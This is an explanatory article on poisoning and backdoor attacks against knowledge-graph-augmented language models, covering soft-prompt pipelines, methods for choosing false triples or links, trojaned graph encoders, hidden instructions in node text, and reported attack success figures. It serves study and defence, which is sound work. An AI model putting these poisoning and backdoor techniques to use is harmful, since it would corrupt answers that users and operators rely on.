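# Poisoning attacks on knowledge-graph-augmented language models through graph embeddings and soft prompts

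## How a knowledge graph reaches a language model

A language model that answers questions from a knowledge graph can receive the graph in two forms at once. The system writes the relevant part of the graph into the prompt as ordinary text. It also runs that part through a small neural network, which produces a list of numbers that the system places before the words of the prompt. Anyone who can tamper with the graph can try to change the answer through either the text or the numbers, and a filter that checks only text covers only the first route. When Lyu, Han and colleagues (2026) published an attack on the numerical route in *BadSKP*, they knew of no earlier one designed for systems of this kind.

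A knowledge graph (KG) is a database that stores facts as links (edges) between entities (nodes). Each fact is a triple of head entity, relation and tail entity, such as (Paris, capital of, France). Tian, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Prompting with Large Language Models*, write the graph as $\mathcal{G} = (\mathcal{E}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{T})$, with $\mathcal{E}$ for the entities, $\mathcal{R}$ for the relations and $\mathcal{T}$ for the triples. Freebase, the KG behind WebQSP and CWQ, two sets of test questions that recur in this literature, holds about 88 million entities, 20 thousand relations and 126 million triples, according to Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*. Entities usually also have a text name or short description, called the node attribute.

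Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching outside material for a question and giving both to the language model. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual version, which retrieves documents. An encoder turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that lies close to the vectors of similar texts, and a vector database stores these embeddings. When a question $q$ arrives, the system embeds it too, and a retriever picks the $k$ documents whose vectors are nearest, $D_q = \mathcal{R}(q, \mathcal{D})$. The language model then generates its answer from the question and these documents, $y = \mathcal{G}(q, D_q)$. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) notes that RAG brings in new or specialised knowledge without frequent retraining of the model. An attacker with write access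 to the database can also add material without retraining the model.

When the retriever searches a graph instead of documents, it returns a subgraph made up of a few entities near the subject of the question and the links among them. The system must then convert this subgraph into a form the language model can process.

### Graphs passed as text

The simplest way to give a language model a subgraph is to write it out in words. *StructGPT* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives the model interfaces for collecting evidence from structured data. The system flattens the evidence into a line of text, the model reasons over it, and the cycle repeats until there is an answer.

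Luo and colleagues train the model to plan first by proposing relation paths, which are sequences of relations with the entities left blank. For "Who is the child of Alice?" the plan is "married to, then father of". A breadth-first search from Alice finds a chain in the graph that fits this plan, Alice → Bob → Charlie, and the model receives it as a sentence. Relations change less often than entities do, so a plan made of relations can match facts added to the graph after training.

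In *Think-on-Graph*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) use the language model to choose which paths to follow through the graph. The system lists all outgoing and incoming relations of the entities in the question, and the model selects the few that look most useful. The system follows those relations, and the model then selects among the entities they lead to. After each round, the model decides whether it has enough information to answer. With $N$ paths and a maximum depth of $D$, the method needs at most $2ND + D + 1$ calls to the model, or 22 at the researchers' setting of $N = D = 3$. It requires no training, and the researchers ran it on ChatGPT and GPT-4 through OpenAI's public interface.

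All these systems put node text into the prompt as words, including any instruction hidden in a node attribute. Lyu and colleagues found that attackers can use such instructions to take over text-only systems much more easily than systems that pass graph data to the model in numerical form.

### One question through two channels

The numerical route relies on a language model's ability to process vectors that do not correspond to any word. The model's first layer looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token (a word or a piece of one), and every later layer works only on those vectors. A soft prompt is one or more vectors without corresponding words, fed in alongside the word embeddings.

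In prompt tuning, the original form of the technique, a soft prompt is a block of parameters that a developer trains for one task while the model's own weights stay fixed. The developer then uses the same block for every question. With a graph soft prompt, the system instead computes the prompt for each question from the subgraph that the retriever returned, so changing the subgraph changes the prompt.

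*G-Retriever* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) presents the design that most of the attack work targets. Lyu and colleagues use the question "What newspapers are associated with Cornell University?" as their running example. Suppose the graph holds the answer one link away from the university.

**Retrieval.** Before any question arrives, a text encoder (SentenceBert, in the experiments) has turned the text of every node and every link into a vector: $z_n = \mathrm{LM}(x_n)$ for a node $n$ with text $x_n$. The system encodes the question in the same way and ranks nodes and links by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The top $k$ nodes receive prizes from $k$ down to 1, the top links likewise, and everything else receives zero. The system then looks for the connected subgraph that collects the most prize money after paying a fixed cost $C_e$ for each link:

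$$S^* = \underset{S \subseteq G,\ S\ \text{connected}}{\arg\max} \ \sum_{n \in V_S} \mathrm{prize}(n) + \sum_{e \in E_S} \mathrm{prize}(e) - |E_S| \, C_e$$

On WebQSP the researchers gave prizes to three nodes and five links and set the cost of a link at 0.5. It is therefore worth including two links with no prize, at a total cost of 1, to reach a node with a prize of 3. This scoring already limits an attacker, because retrieval leaves out a planted node unless it looks relevant to the question or lies on a path to something that does. Retrieval reduces the average WebQSP graph from 1,371 nodes and about 100,000 tokens of text to 18 nodes and 610 tokens.

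**The textual channel.** The system writes the retrieved subgraph $\mathcal{G}_q$ as a list of nodes and links, much like a spreadsheet file, and joins the question to it. The model's embedding layer turns the result into token vectors. In the notation of Lyu and colleagues,

$$E_t = f_{\mathrm{emb}}([T(\mathcal{G}_q); q]),$$

where $T$ writes the graph out as text, the semicolon joins two pieces end to end, and $f_{\mathrm{emb}}$ is the embedding layer. The result $E_t$ is a table with one row for each token, and each row is that token's vector.

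**The graph channel.** The same subgraph takes a separate path. A text encoder supplies a starting vector for each node from its attribute, $x_v = f_{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathcal{A}(v))$. A graph neural network (GNN), a network that computes a vector for each node from its own features and those of its neighbours, then updates these vectors in rounds. In a graph attention network, a common type, one round looks roughly like this:

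$$h_v' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \alpha_{vu} \, W h_u\Big)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, $W$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, and the weights $\alpha_{vu}$ sum to one and set how much each neighbour counts. After one round, the vector for Cornell University contains some information about its newspapers, and after two rounds, some information about whatever the newspapers link to. He et al. used four layers of a related type, the Graph Transformer, in their experiments, so the text of one node can affect the vectors of nodes four links away.

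The system then pools: it averages the node vectors into a single vector for the whole subgraph. With 18 nodes, each counts directly for one eighteenth of the average, on top of what it has passed to its neighbours. That vector lives in the GNN's own space, which the language model has never met. A projector, a small trained network (here a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), maps it to a vector of the same length as a word embedding:

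$$\tilde{e}_{\mathcal{G}_q} = \mathrm{MLP}(g(\mathcal{G}_q)),$$

with $g$ standing for the GNN and the pooling together.

**Joining the two.** The system puts this one vector in front of the token vectors and the language model processes the sequence $[\tilde{e}_{\mathcal{G}_q}; E_t]$ as it would any other, generating an answer $Y$ token by token:

$$p(Y \mid \mathcal{G}_q, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{r} p\big(y_i \mid y_{<i}, [\tilde{e}_{\mathcal{G}_q}; E_t]\big)$$

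During training the language model's weights stay frozen. Only the GNN and the projector learn, from the error in the answers.

For the Cornell question, Lyu and colleagues report that G-Retriever on the open model LLaMA 2-7B answers "The Cornellian, The Daily Sun." When they removed the graph vector and left the clean text in place, the same model answered that no newspapers were associated with the university. The pattern also holds across a whole test set, WebQSP, on which He and colleagues measured Hits@1, the share of questions for which the system's top answer is right. The full system scored 70.5%, compared with 54.6% without the graph encoder and 57.0% without the written-out graph. The encoder supplies only one vector, placed before several hundred others, but removing it lowered the score about as much as removing all the graph's text.

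The vector is an average of 18 nodes, so it does not preserve names well. He and colleagues asked a system with a graph soft prompt and no retrieval to list the nodes and links that supported its answers, and checked 100 responses by hand. Only 31% of the nodes and 12% of the links it listed existed in the graph, compared with 77% and 76% for G-Retriever. The text therefore seems to supply exact wording, while the vector supplies something closer to the gist. It is less clear what that gist contains, and the explanations of why some attacks fail depend on it.

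### Graph Neural Prompting and other designs

Graph Neural Prompting (GNP), which Tian and colleagues published a few months before G-Retriever, answers multiple-choice questions. For each option, the system matches words in the question and the option to entities in the graph, then retrieves those entities and everything within two links of them. A graph attention network computes the node vectors, and a self-attention layer then weighs the nodes against one another.

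The next step, cross-modality pooling, compares the nodes with the words of the question. Let $H_2$ be the node vectors so far and $\mathcal{T}'$ the token vectors of the input text, resized to match. Then

$$H_3 = \mathrm{softmax}\big(H_2 \, \mathcal{T}'^{\top} / \sqrt{d_g}\big) \, \mathcal{T}'$$

and the average of $H_3$ goes through the projector to become the soft prompt. The formula has an odd consequence. Softmax turns each row of similarities into weights that sum to one, so every row of $H_3$ is a weighted average of *text* vectors, and the graph only decides the weights. Taken literally, tampering with the graph could shift emphasis among the words of the question but could not bring in content from outside it. Implementations of attention often add the original node vectors back in at this point, which would remove the limit, so it would be unwise to count on this as a defence.

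GNP, as Tian and colleagues published it, also differs from G-Retriever in that it doesn't give the model the subgraph as text. The model receives the context, the question and the options as text, and the graph only as a vector. Lyu and colleagues describe GNP as a two-channel system and run it on LLaMA 2-7B with open questions, so they appear to have attacked an adapted version. The difference matters for their results because a model that receives no node text cannot follow an instruction hidden in it.

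Tian and colleagues left the triples out of the prompt because adding them as text lowered accuracy in their tests. They compared several ways of supplying the graph to a frozen 3-billion-parameter model from FLAN-T5, an open model family from Google. Averaged over six test sets, the model alone answered 64.5% of questions correctly. Adding triples as text lowered this to between 58.4% and 60.3%, depending on the method, while GNP raised it to 74.4%. The 11-billion-parameter model scored 66.9% alone and 77.8% with GNP. These models are small by present standards, so the results are poor evidence of how well a current model handles triples in its prompt, but they explain why researchers wanted a way to supply the graph other than as text.

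The projector's contribution varies with the design. Removing it lowered the smaller GNP system's score by nearly seven percentage points on one test of elementary science questions, but lowered G-Retriever's score on WebQSP by less than one point.

Other systems use the same idea for other tasks. GraphPrompter (*Can we Soft Prompt LLMs for Graph Learning Tasks?*, 2024) combines a GNN with a language model to classify nodes and predict missing links. LLaGA arranges each node's neighbourhood in a fixed sequence and projects that sequence without using a GNN. Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025) attack both systems in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*. For graph question answering, He and colleagues named trainable retrieval as a next step, and *Towards a Learnable Retriever for Textual Graph Question Answering* (2026) pursues this with a retriever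 that has its own parameters.

### What "graph embedding" refers to

"Graph embedding" can mean at least three different objects, and an attack that changes one may leave the others unchanged.

Knowledge graph embeddings (KGE) are vectors for entities and relations that a model learns from the triples alone and uses to score whether a fact is plausible. In DistMult, a widely used method, the score of a triple with vectors $\mathbf{h}$, $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{t}$ is

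$$\phi = \langle \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{r}, \mathbf{t} \rangle = \sum_i h_i \, r_i \, t_i$$

and training pushes the score up for triples in the graph and down for random ones. (Since multiplication does not care about order, DistMult gives "Paris, capital of, France" and "France, capital of, Paris" the same score.) The entity's name plays no part in this. Someone could rename every entity in Freebase and the vectors would come out the same. Adding or deleting triples does move them, once the operator trains again.

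By contrast, the text encoder SentenceBert computes vectors for node attributes from the wording of a name or description, regardless of the node's links. Changing a description changes its vector as soon as the system encodes it again, without any training. G-Retriever uses these vectors to find relevant nodes, and nearly every later step depends on them.

The pooled GNN vector describes a retrieved subgraph rather than a single entity. The system computes it when the question arrives, and it depends on the nodes' text, the links between them and the GNN's weights. The projector then turns this vector into a soft prompt.

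Some systems combine KGE methods with a GNN. GNP runs a GNN over precomputed entity vectors and also trains it to predict hidden links, using DistMult to score them. But G-Retriever uses no KGE vectors, so evidence that a few false triples can shift such vectors does not show that the same triples would shift its soft prompt.

### Which models can take a soft prompt

A soft prompt enters after the embedding layer, so whoever runs the system must be able to insert vectors there, which a service that accepts only text doesn't allow. Training also requires propagating the error in the answer back through the whole language model to the projector and the GNN. These requirements restrict the technique to models with open weights and models that a company runs in-house. He and colleagues used Llama 2, and Tian and colleagues used FLAN-T5, both of which have open weights. Think-on-Graph can run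 on a closed commercial model because it sends the model only text.

It is unclear how much software in daily use works this way. Tian and colleagues evaluated GNP on six question sets, He and colleagues evaluated G-Retriever on three, and Lyu and colleagues ran their attack on questions from two. These benchmark experiments on research systems do not establish that anyone has deployed the design in a product. Practical relevance is much easier to argue for ordinary document RAG, which Google Search and Microsoft Bing are exploring, according to Arzanipour and colleagues.

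### Where an attacker can write

An attacker can change the pipeline in five places, which differ in how much of the damage would show up in the text.

| Place | What the attacker changes | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | Material from which software later builds or updates the graph | Through the graph, in both channels |
| Node text | The name or description of an entity, or the text of a new one | As words in the prompt, and through the text encoder into the soft prompt |
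| Links | Which facts exist, and which nodes are neighbours | Through retrieval, the written-out graph and the GNN |
| Stored vectors | Entries in the index, or node vectors saved in advance | Through retrieval or the soft prompt, with the text unchanged |
| Supplied modules | Weights of a text encoder, GNN or projector from an outside source | Through retrieval or the soft prompt, with the graph unchanged |

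The evidence for these attacks is uneven. Lyu and colleagues test changes to node text, new nodes with their links, and a tampered soft-prompt module. They assume that a third party or the public maintains the graph, and that a developer downloads the module from a repository such as Hugging Face. Olatunji and colleagues alter links and node features. Arzanipour and colleagues define attacks through added documents. Their pipeline includes a vector database, but in their formal attack, false vectors enter it when the system encodes a false document. The architecture also leaves room for an attacker to rewrite stored vectors directly, though there is less experimental work on this. Systems that combine graph, vector and keyword search give an attacker more places to insert or change data.

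Poisoning means tampering with data that a system will later train on or retrieve. Arzanipour and colleagues formalise the retrieval case: the attacker adds a set of crafted documents $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{poi}}$ to the knowledge base $\mathcal{D}$, and succeeds on a target question $q^*$ if the retriever returns at least one of them,

$$\mathcal{R}(q^*; \mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{poi}}) \cap \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{poi}} \neq \emptyset.$$

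This is a low bar, since the model may receive the planted material and still answer correctly.

An evasion attack alters the input when the model is in use, after clean training. Graph-learning researchers, including Olatunji and colleagues, strictly separate this from poisoning, which they define as an attack at training time. If someone edits a graph after the GNN and projector have finished training, these researchers would call it evasion, but RAG researchers would call it poisoning. Lyu and colleagues follow the RAG usage. Their *frozen* setting is this case, with a clean module and a tampered graph. In their *trojaned* setting, the attacker also supplies the module that makes the soft prompt.

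A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In this literature the trigger is often an entity. For example, the model mishandles questions about Cornell University but answers all others normally, which makes the fault hard to notice in routine testing. Lyu and colleagues try to make the model either refuse to answer, which they call denial of service, or give an irrelevant or misleading answer.

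The terms white-box and black-box describe what an attacker knows about the system. A black-box attacker can send questions and observe answers, while a white-box attacker can also inspect some or all of the internals, such as the retriever's weights or the document embeddings. Neither term specifies what the attacker can change. The white-box attacker in *BadSKP* knows the retrieval method, the graph encoder and the exact language model, but cannot alter the language model's weights or intercept users' questions. Lyu and colleagues present this as a worst case and do not claim that real deployments expose this much. Olatunji and colleagues use black-box for an attacker who knows nothing about the model's architecture but has complete access to its training or test data, which is much more access than an ordinary user has.

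Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targeted queries on which the system does what the attacker wanted. Lyu and colleagues count a success when the output contains the target string or, for refusals, a typical refusal phrase. ASR is fairly easy to interpret for refusals, because a working system rarely refuses an ordinary request, such as naming a newspaper. It is harder to interpret for misleading answers, because some wrong answers would occur anyway. In their tests with no attacker present, G-Retriever answers between 55% and 73% of ordinary questions correctly. An ASR for misleading answers therefore means little without the rate on an untouched graph for comparison.

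## Moving embeddings by adding and deleting links

Adding or deleting a link changes knowledge graph embeddings (KGE) only after the operator retrains them, but it can change the output of a GNN or a projector as early as the next question. Researchers have attacked KGE models since at least 2019. Attacks on the links used by projector models are more recent, and the two groups of experiments measure different things.

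### How a false triple moves a vector

TransE, one of the simplest KGE models, treats a relation as a step from one entity to another. It scores a triple by

$$f(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{r}, \mathbf{t}) = -\lVert \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{r} - \mathbf{t} \rVert$$

which reaches its maximum of zero when head plus relation lands exactly on the tail.

Suppose Cornell University has the vector $\mathbf{h} = (1, 0)$ and the relation "has newspaper" has the vector $\mathbf{r} = (0, 1)$, so their sum is $(1, 1)$. The Cornell Daily Sun is at $\mathbf{t} = (1, 1)$, exactly at that point, and an unrelated newspaper is at $\mathbf{t}' = (1.8, 1)$, 0.8 away, so the model ranks the Sun first. If poisoned triples move Cornell to $(1.5, 0)$, the sum becomes $(1.5, 1)$. The Sun is then 0.5 away and the unrelated newspaper 0.3 away, so the model ranks the false fact first, although neither newspaper has moved. The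 ranking changes once Cornell has moved more than 0.4 in this direction, which is half the distance between the two newspapers.

Each triple about Cornell pulls its vector towards the point $\mathbf{t} - \mathbf{r}$ for that triple. If we assume, for simplicity, that training minimises the squared distances and keeps every other vector fixed, Cornell's vector settles at the average of these points. Three genuine facts that put it at $(1, 0)$ and one planted fact that puts it at $(3, 0)$ give an average of $(1.5, 0)$, as in the example. With thirty genuine facts, the same planted fact would move it only to about $(1.06, 0)$, and the Sun would stay well ahead.

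Real training moves all the vectors together and pushes them away from random false triples, so this arithmetic is only a guide. It suggests that entities with few facts should be the easiest to move, and the KGE experiments broadly support this.

### Attacks on trained embeddings

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) described *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* as the first study of how vulnerable these models are. Their attacker chooses a target fact that is missing from the training graph and can add or delete up to a fixed number of triples. The attack can aim to make the target more or less plausible, but the experiments only test making it less plausible. The attack shifts the embeddings of entities rather than relations, because a relation appears in far more facts than any one entity, which makes its embedding harder to move.

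The attacker begins by working out which way to push the head entity. The gradient of the score gives the direction in which plausibility falls fastest:

$$\boldsymbol{\epsilon}^* = -\epsilon \, \frac{\partial f(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{r}, \mathbf{t})}{\partial \mathbf{h}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step. The attacker then scores every candidate triple that could be added to the head entity:

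$$\eta^{+} = \lambda_2 \, f(\mathbf{h} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}^*, \mathbf{r}_j, \mathbf{t}_j) - \lambda_3 \, f(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{r}_j, \mathbf{t}_j)$$

The weights $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ balance the two terms. A candidate addition scores high if it would fit the entity well in its new position and badly in its old one. For deletions, the attacker removes facts that fit the old position well and the new one badly, since these would hold the entity in place. None of this requires retraining the model, and even the slowest version took about 14 seconds per target on a laptop.

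This direct attack is vulnerable to detection because someone checking a suspicious fact would look first at other facts about the same entities. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed an indirect attack, which edits facts about more distant entities and relies on training to carry the shift back along the links. The number of facts a curator would have to check grows exponentially with the distance, but much of the shift is lost on the way, especially when it passes through an entity with many other facts.

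The researchers tested both attacks on 100 target facts from each of two graphs, FB15K, a subset of Freebase, and WN18, which comes from the lexical database WordNet. They measured Hits@10, which is how often the correct entity appears among the model's top ten. On WN18, deleting one well-chosen fact per target lowered TransE from 0.70 to 0.26 and RESCAL, an older model that multiplies vectors and matrices, from 0.72 to 0.05. Random deletions left TransE at 0.71 and RESCAL at 0.67. On FB15K, which has more facts per entity, four deletions per target lowered TransE only from 0.49 to 0.37. Adding facts did less damage than deleting them. On WN18, six additions per target lowered TransE to 0.53.

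The indirect attack lost most of this effect. Twenty additions per target on WN18 lowered TransE from 0.70 to 0.67. On FB15K, twenty indirect deletions lowered RESCAL from 0.42 to 0.34, but random deletions of the same kind lowered it to 0.36. The experiments went only one link away from the target entity, so they do not test the argument that distant edits are exponentially harder to find.

#### Deleting the fact behind a prediction

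An attacker can choose an edit more precisely by finding the training fact that contributes most to the prediction. In *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) borrowed techniques for this from research on explaining neural networks. The simplest technique compares the feature vectors of triples. In DistMult, for instance, a triple's feature vector is the component-by-component product of its head, relation and tail vectors. The attacker deletes the neighbouring triple whose feature vector is most similar to the target's. To attack by addition instead, the attacker takes this same triple, replaces one of its entities with the most dissimilar entity in the graph, and adds the result to the graph.

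This attacker can read the learned embeddings but can only change them by editing the training graph, with one edit per target. The experiments used WN18RR and FB15k-237, revised versions of the two older graphs. The researchers selected 100 targets that the clean model ranked first and measured the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of one divided by the correct entity's rank. It therefore starts at 1.00, and would be 0.50 if the correct entity always came second. For DistMult, the results after retraining were:

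| Graph and type of edit | Random edit anywhere | Random edit near the target | Best chosen edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, deletion | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| WN18RR, addition | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| FB15k-237, deletion | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| FB15k-237, addition | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

On FB15k-237, a hundred random deletions from about 272,000 training facts should do almost no harm, yet the MRR fell from 1.00 to 0.68. Most of that drop probably comes from retraining, since the clean model had ranked every target first partly by luck, which a second training run wouldn't fully repeat. The best deletion lowered the MRR by 0.12 relative to random deletions, compared with 0.44 relative to the clean model. On WN18RR, random edits changed very little, so the fall to 0.25 came from deleting the right fact. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the difference to sparsity, since a target in WN18RR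 has fewer neighbouring facts to support it.

The techniques that needed more computation brought little benefit. Influence functions, which use second derivatives to estimate the effect of removing a training example, were no better overall than comparing the angles between feature vectors. On TransE with WN18RR, none of the methods for choosing which links to add beat a random edit near the target.

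#### Promoting a decoy

Additions are probably the more realistic threat to a graph that accepts public contributions, but they are harder to choose. Any entity can take any relation to any other entity, which on FB15k-237 gives millions of candidates for each target. Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, narrowed the search by promoting a decoy. To push down the Cornell Daily Sun as Cornell's newspaper, the attacker raises the score of some other newspaper in the same role. The planted triples make the decoy follow from a regularity that the model has learned:

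- **Symmetry:** the attacker plants the decoy with head and tail exchanged, keeping the relation.
- **Inversion:** the attacker again exchanges head and tail, but uses a relation with the opposite meaning, such as "is owned by" for "owns".
- **Composition:** the attacker plants two triples that lead to the decoy through a third entity.

The attacker finds suitable relations by doing arithmetic on their vectors. In TransE, two relations are inverses if their vectors add up to roughly zero, and two relations compose into a third if the sum of their vectors is close to the third relation's vector.

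The planted triple is never the decoy itself, because the standard test ignores any competing triple that is already in the graph. A real attacker isn't bound by this rule and could add the false fact directly. Planting a different triple might still help hide which claim the attacker cares about.

Symmetry was the most effective of the three patterns. DistMult gives a triple and its reverse the same score, so planting the reversed decoy amounts to planting the decoy. With TransE, the reversed decoy in the earlier example instead pulls Cornell towards $\mathbf{t}' + \mathbf{r} = (1.8, 2)$. If Cornell moves a quarter of the way there, to $(1.2, 0.5)$, the true newspaper's distance grows from 0 to 0.54 while the decoy's stays at about 0.78. The decoy still ranks below the true newspaper, but the true fact has become less plausible, and other entities may now rank above the newspaper.

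The researchers attacked about 1,200 to 1,400 facts at a time on WN18RR, choosing facts that the clean model ranked in its top ten. The best symmetry attack lowered the MRR of DistMult from 0.90 to 0.57 and that of ConvE, a model with a small convolutional network, from 0.92 to 0.61. With random edits near the targets, the MRR was 0.86 for DistMult and 0.90 for ConvE. The effects were smaller on FB15k-237, where the inversion and composition attacks did about as well as random edits.

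Some attacks backfired. Composition raised the MRR of TransE on WN18RR from 0.36 to 0.53, so the targets became easier to predict. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the decoys' ranks also improved, and they suggest that the added patterns improved all the model's predictions. One of their three methods for choosing a symmetry decoy also raised TransE's MRR, to 0.57. An attacker who guesses wrongly about the operator's KGE model could therefore strengthen the fact they want to suppress.

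Later attacks had other targets or put more effort into concealment. ROAR (2023) attacks systems that use embeddings to answer multi-step logical queries over a knowledge graph. MaSS (2023) aims to plant facts that make semantic sense, and to do so without depending on a particular KGE model. Researchers have also attacked federated KGE, in which several organisations train embeddings together without pooling their graphs, so a single dishonest participant can influence vectors the others use.

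### From a poisoned embedding to a language model's answer

The 2019 and 2021 experiments measure effects only on the rank of a fact. They involve no language model, so we can't infer from them how often a shifted KGE vector would change an answer. G-Retriever has no KGE vectors to poison, but an attack might reach Graph Neural Prompting through the precomputed entity vectors its GNN starts from.

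Several steps along that route could weaken the attack. The poisoned entity is only one of the nodes that the GNN combines and the system later averages. The operator would also have to retrain the GNN and projector, because a projector trained on the old embeddings would work poorly on the new ones. Two KGE training runs can arrange the same entities in different orientations, because TransE, for example, depends only on distances, which stay the same when all the vectors are rotated together. Retraining the GNN and projector uses correct answers, and it might teach the projector to compensate for part of the shift.

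To test this, an experiment would need to poison the triples, retrain each component in turn and count how many answers change. It would also have to separate the vector's effect from the effect of the planted triple itself, because a two-channel system could retrieve that triple and write it into the prompt.

### Changing links behind a projector

Experiments with projector models do include a language model, but the task is usually node classification. In a citation graph, for example, each node is a paper with a title and abstract, each link is a citation, and the model assigns each paper to one of a few topics. The attacker tries to lower accuracy rather than produce a particular false answer.

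Differences between classifying papers in a citation graph and answering questions with a knowledge graph affect how far these results carry over. Papers mostly cite papers on the same topic, so a paper's neighbours are a strong clue to its label, and false citations directly corrupt that clue. In a knowledge graph, Cornell's neighbours include newspapers, cities and people, and the type of each link matters. Question answering also has a retrieval step that may leave out the altered links.

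Olatunji and colleagues attacked LLaGA and GraphPrompter on the citation graphs Cora (2,708 papers), Citeseer (3,327) and PubMed (19,717). They changed 10% of the links using two established attacks, Nettack and Metattack. Both choose their edits using a simplified two-layer GNN as a stand-in, so neither needs to query the language model. Nettack targets one node at a time. It scores each possible change to the links around that node by how far the change pushes the stand-in towards a wrong label, and keeps the highest-scoring changes. Metattack optimises the links across the whole graph, calculating which changes would do the most damage after the stand-in has trained on them.

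The researchers ran each attack both as poisoning, where they retrained the projector on the altered graph, and as evasion, where they trained on the clean graph and altered it only when the model was in use. Under Metattack, LLaGA's accuracy on Cora fell from 0.89 to 0.79 with poisoning, a relative loss of 11%, and to 0.44 with evasion, a loss of 51%. Across the three graphs, poisoning through altered links never reduced either model's accuracy by much more than 11%.

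One plausible reason for the gap is that retraining lets the projector adapt to the altered graph, whereas evasion presents it with patterns absent from its training data. The evasion figure is the relevant one for a retrieval system because it corresponds to the frozen setting.

Accuracy fell less on PubMed than on Cora. LLaGA's accuracy on PubMed fell from 0.90 to 0.73 under the Metattack evasion. Olatunji and colleagues attribute the difference to density and conclude that denser graphs are more vulnerable, which would be the opposite of what Bhardwaj and colleagues found for KGE models. But Cora is denser only in the share of possible links that exist, which tends to shrink as a graph grows. Cora has 2.0 links per paper and PubMed about 2.2. PubMed also has only three topics to choose from, compared with seven in Cora, so density seems a weak explanation.

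### The empty slots in LLaGA's template

Olatunji and colleagues found that attackers can exploit LLaGA's fixed node sequence. The system builds a tree with the paper at the root and gives every node the same number of children, for example ten, sampled from that node's neighbours. If a node has too few neighbours, the system fills the remaining slots with placeholders. The average paper in Cora has about four neighbours, so placeholders will often fill more than half of a ten-slot template.

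The attacker adds links from the target to papers outside its neighbourhood, and the system puts those papers where the placeholders would have been. Each position in the sequence represents a structural relation to the root, so the language model receives an irrelevant paper in one of these positions as a genuine neighbour.

Olatunji and colleagues tried three versions. The first fills the empty slots with papers from outside the target's two-link neighbourhood. The second adds just one such paper, chosen because it has very many links, and the third fills every slot with different papers chosen the same way. When the researchers attacked the model in use, these versions lowered accuracy on Cora from 0.89 to 0.42, 0.36 and 0.30 respectively. The second result is the most striking, because that version adds only one link per target. On PubMed, the strongest version lowered accuracy from 0.90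 to 0.76, slightly less than Metattack did.

The larger ArXiv graph, with 169,343 papers, showed the opposite pattern. Evasion lowered accuracy from 0.73 to between 0.60 and 0.71, depending on the version, while poisoning lowered it to between 0.42 and 0.50. The worst case is a relative loss of about 42%, so the effect of poisoning is not always as mild as it was on the smaller graphs. Olatunji and colleagues suggest that ArXiv's structure may be responsible but do not identify which feature matters.

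The choice of language model made almost no difference. LLaGA normally runs on Vicuna-7B, and replacing it with Llama 2-7B changed LLaGA's accuracy under the Metattack evasion attack on Cora from 0.44 to 0.43. The two models are closely related and the same size, so this test is weak evidence about larger or more recent models.

### Is a GNN encoder sturdier?

Olatunji and colleagues conclude that GraphPrompter, which encodes the graph with a GNN, withstands altered links better than LLaGA. They explain that the attack affects only GraphPrompter's GNN and leaves each node's text intact, while LLaGA builds its whole sequence from the altered structure.

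Their own PubMed results are less clear. Both models started at 0.90 accuracy, and GraphPrompter lost more in three of the four comparisons. Nettack lowered GraphPrompter to 0.88 with poisoning and 0.81 with evasion, and LLaGA to 0.89 and 0.84. Metattack poisoning lowered GraphPrompter to 0.85 and LLaGA to 0.89, but Metattack evasion lowered LLaGA's accuracy more. The researchers repeated each experiment three times, and many of these gaps are no larger than the variation between runs, so the PubMed results don't show that either model is more robust.

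In *TrustGLM*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) found a much bigger difference. They trained the same two systems on clean graphs and tested them on altered ones, again using a GNN as a stand-in to choose the edits. Besides Nettack, they used PRBCD, which scales to larger graphs by treating each yes-or-no link as a quantity it can adjust gradually. The table gives accuracy before and after several attacks on the trained models.

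| Experiment | Graph | Attack | LLaGA | GraphPrompter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olatunji and colleagues | Citeseer | Metattack | 71% → 50% | 70% → 56% |
| Olatunji and colleagues | PubMed | Nettack | 90% → 84% | 90% → 81% |
| Olatunji and colleagues | PubMed | Metattack | 90% → 73% | 90% → 77% |
| Zhang, Sheng and colleagues | Cora | Nettack | 88% → 50% | 68% → 61% |
| Zhang, Sheng and colleagues | PubMed | Nettack | 89% → 57% | 94% → 94% |
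| Zhang, Sheng and colleagues | OGB-Products | Nettack | 73% → 30% | 80% → 78% |
| Zhang, Sheng and colleagues | OGB-Arxiv | PRBCD, whole graph | 73% → 46% | 73% → 71% |

The two groups' results differ most on PubMed under Nettack, where LLaGA lost 6 percentage points in one experiment and 32 in the other. Both groups agree that altered links can seriously harm LLaGA. The evidence that GraphPrompter is more robust comes mainly from Zhang, Sheng and colleagues.

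GraphPrompter might also be stable because it hardly uses the links. When Zhang, Sheng and colleagues replaced a few words in the papers' text with similar ones, its accuracy on PubMed fell from 94% to 72%, so it evidently relies on the text. To find out whether its GNN resists bad links or contributes little, one would have to remove all the links and measure the remaining accuracy.

GraphPrompter was also fragile to changes in the prompt that left the graph untouched. On a graph of computer products from Amazon, shuffling the candidate labels in the prompt lowered its accuracy from 78% to 58%, and adding labels from an unrelated field lowered it to 21%. LLaGA lost much less, falling from 87% to 82% in the first test and to 78% in the second.

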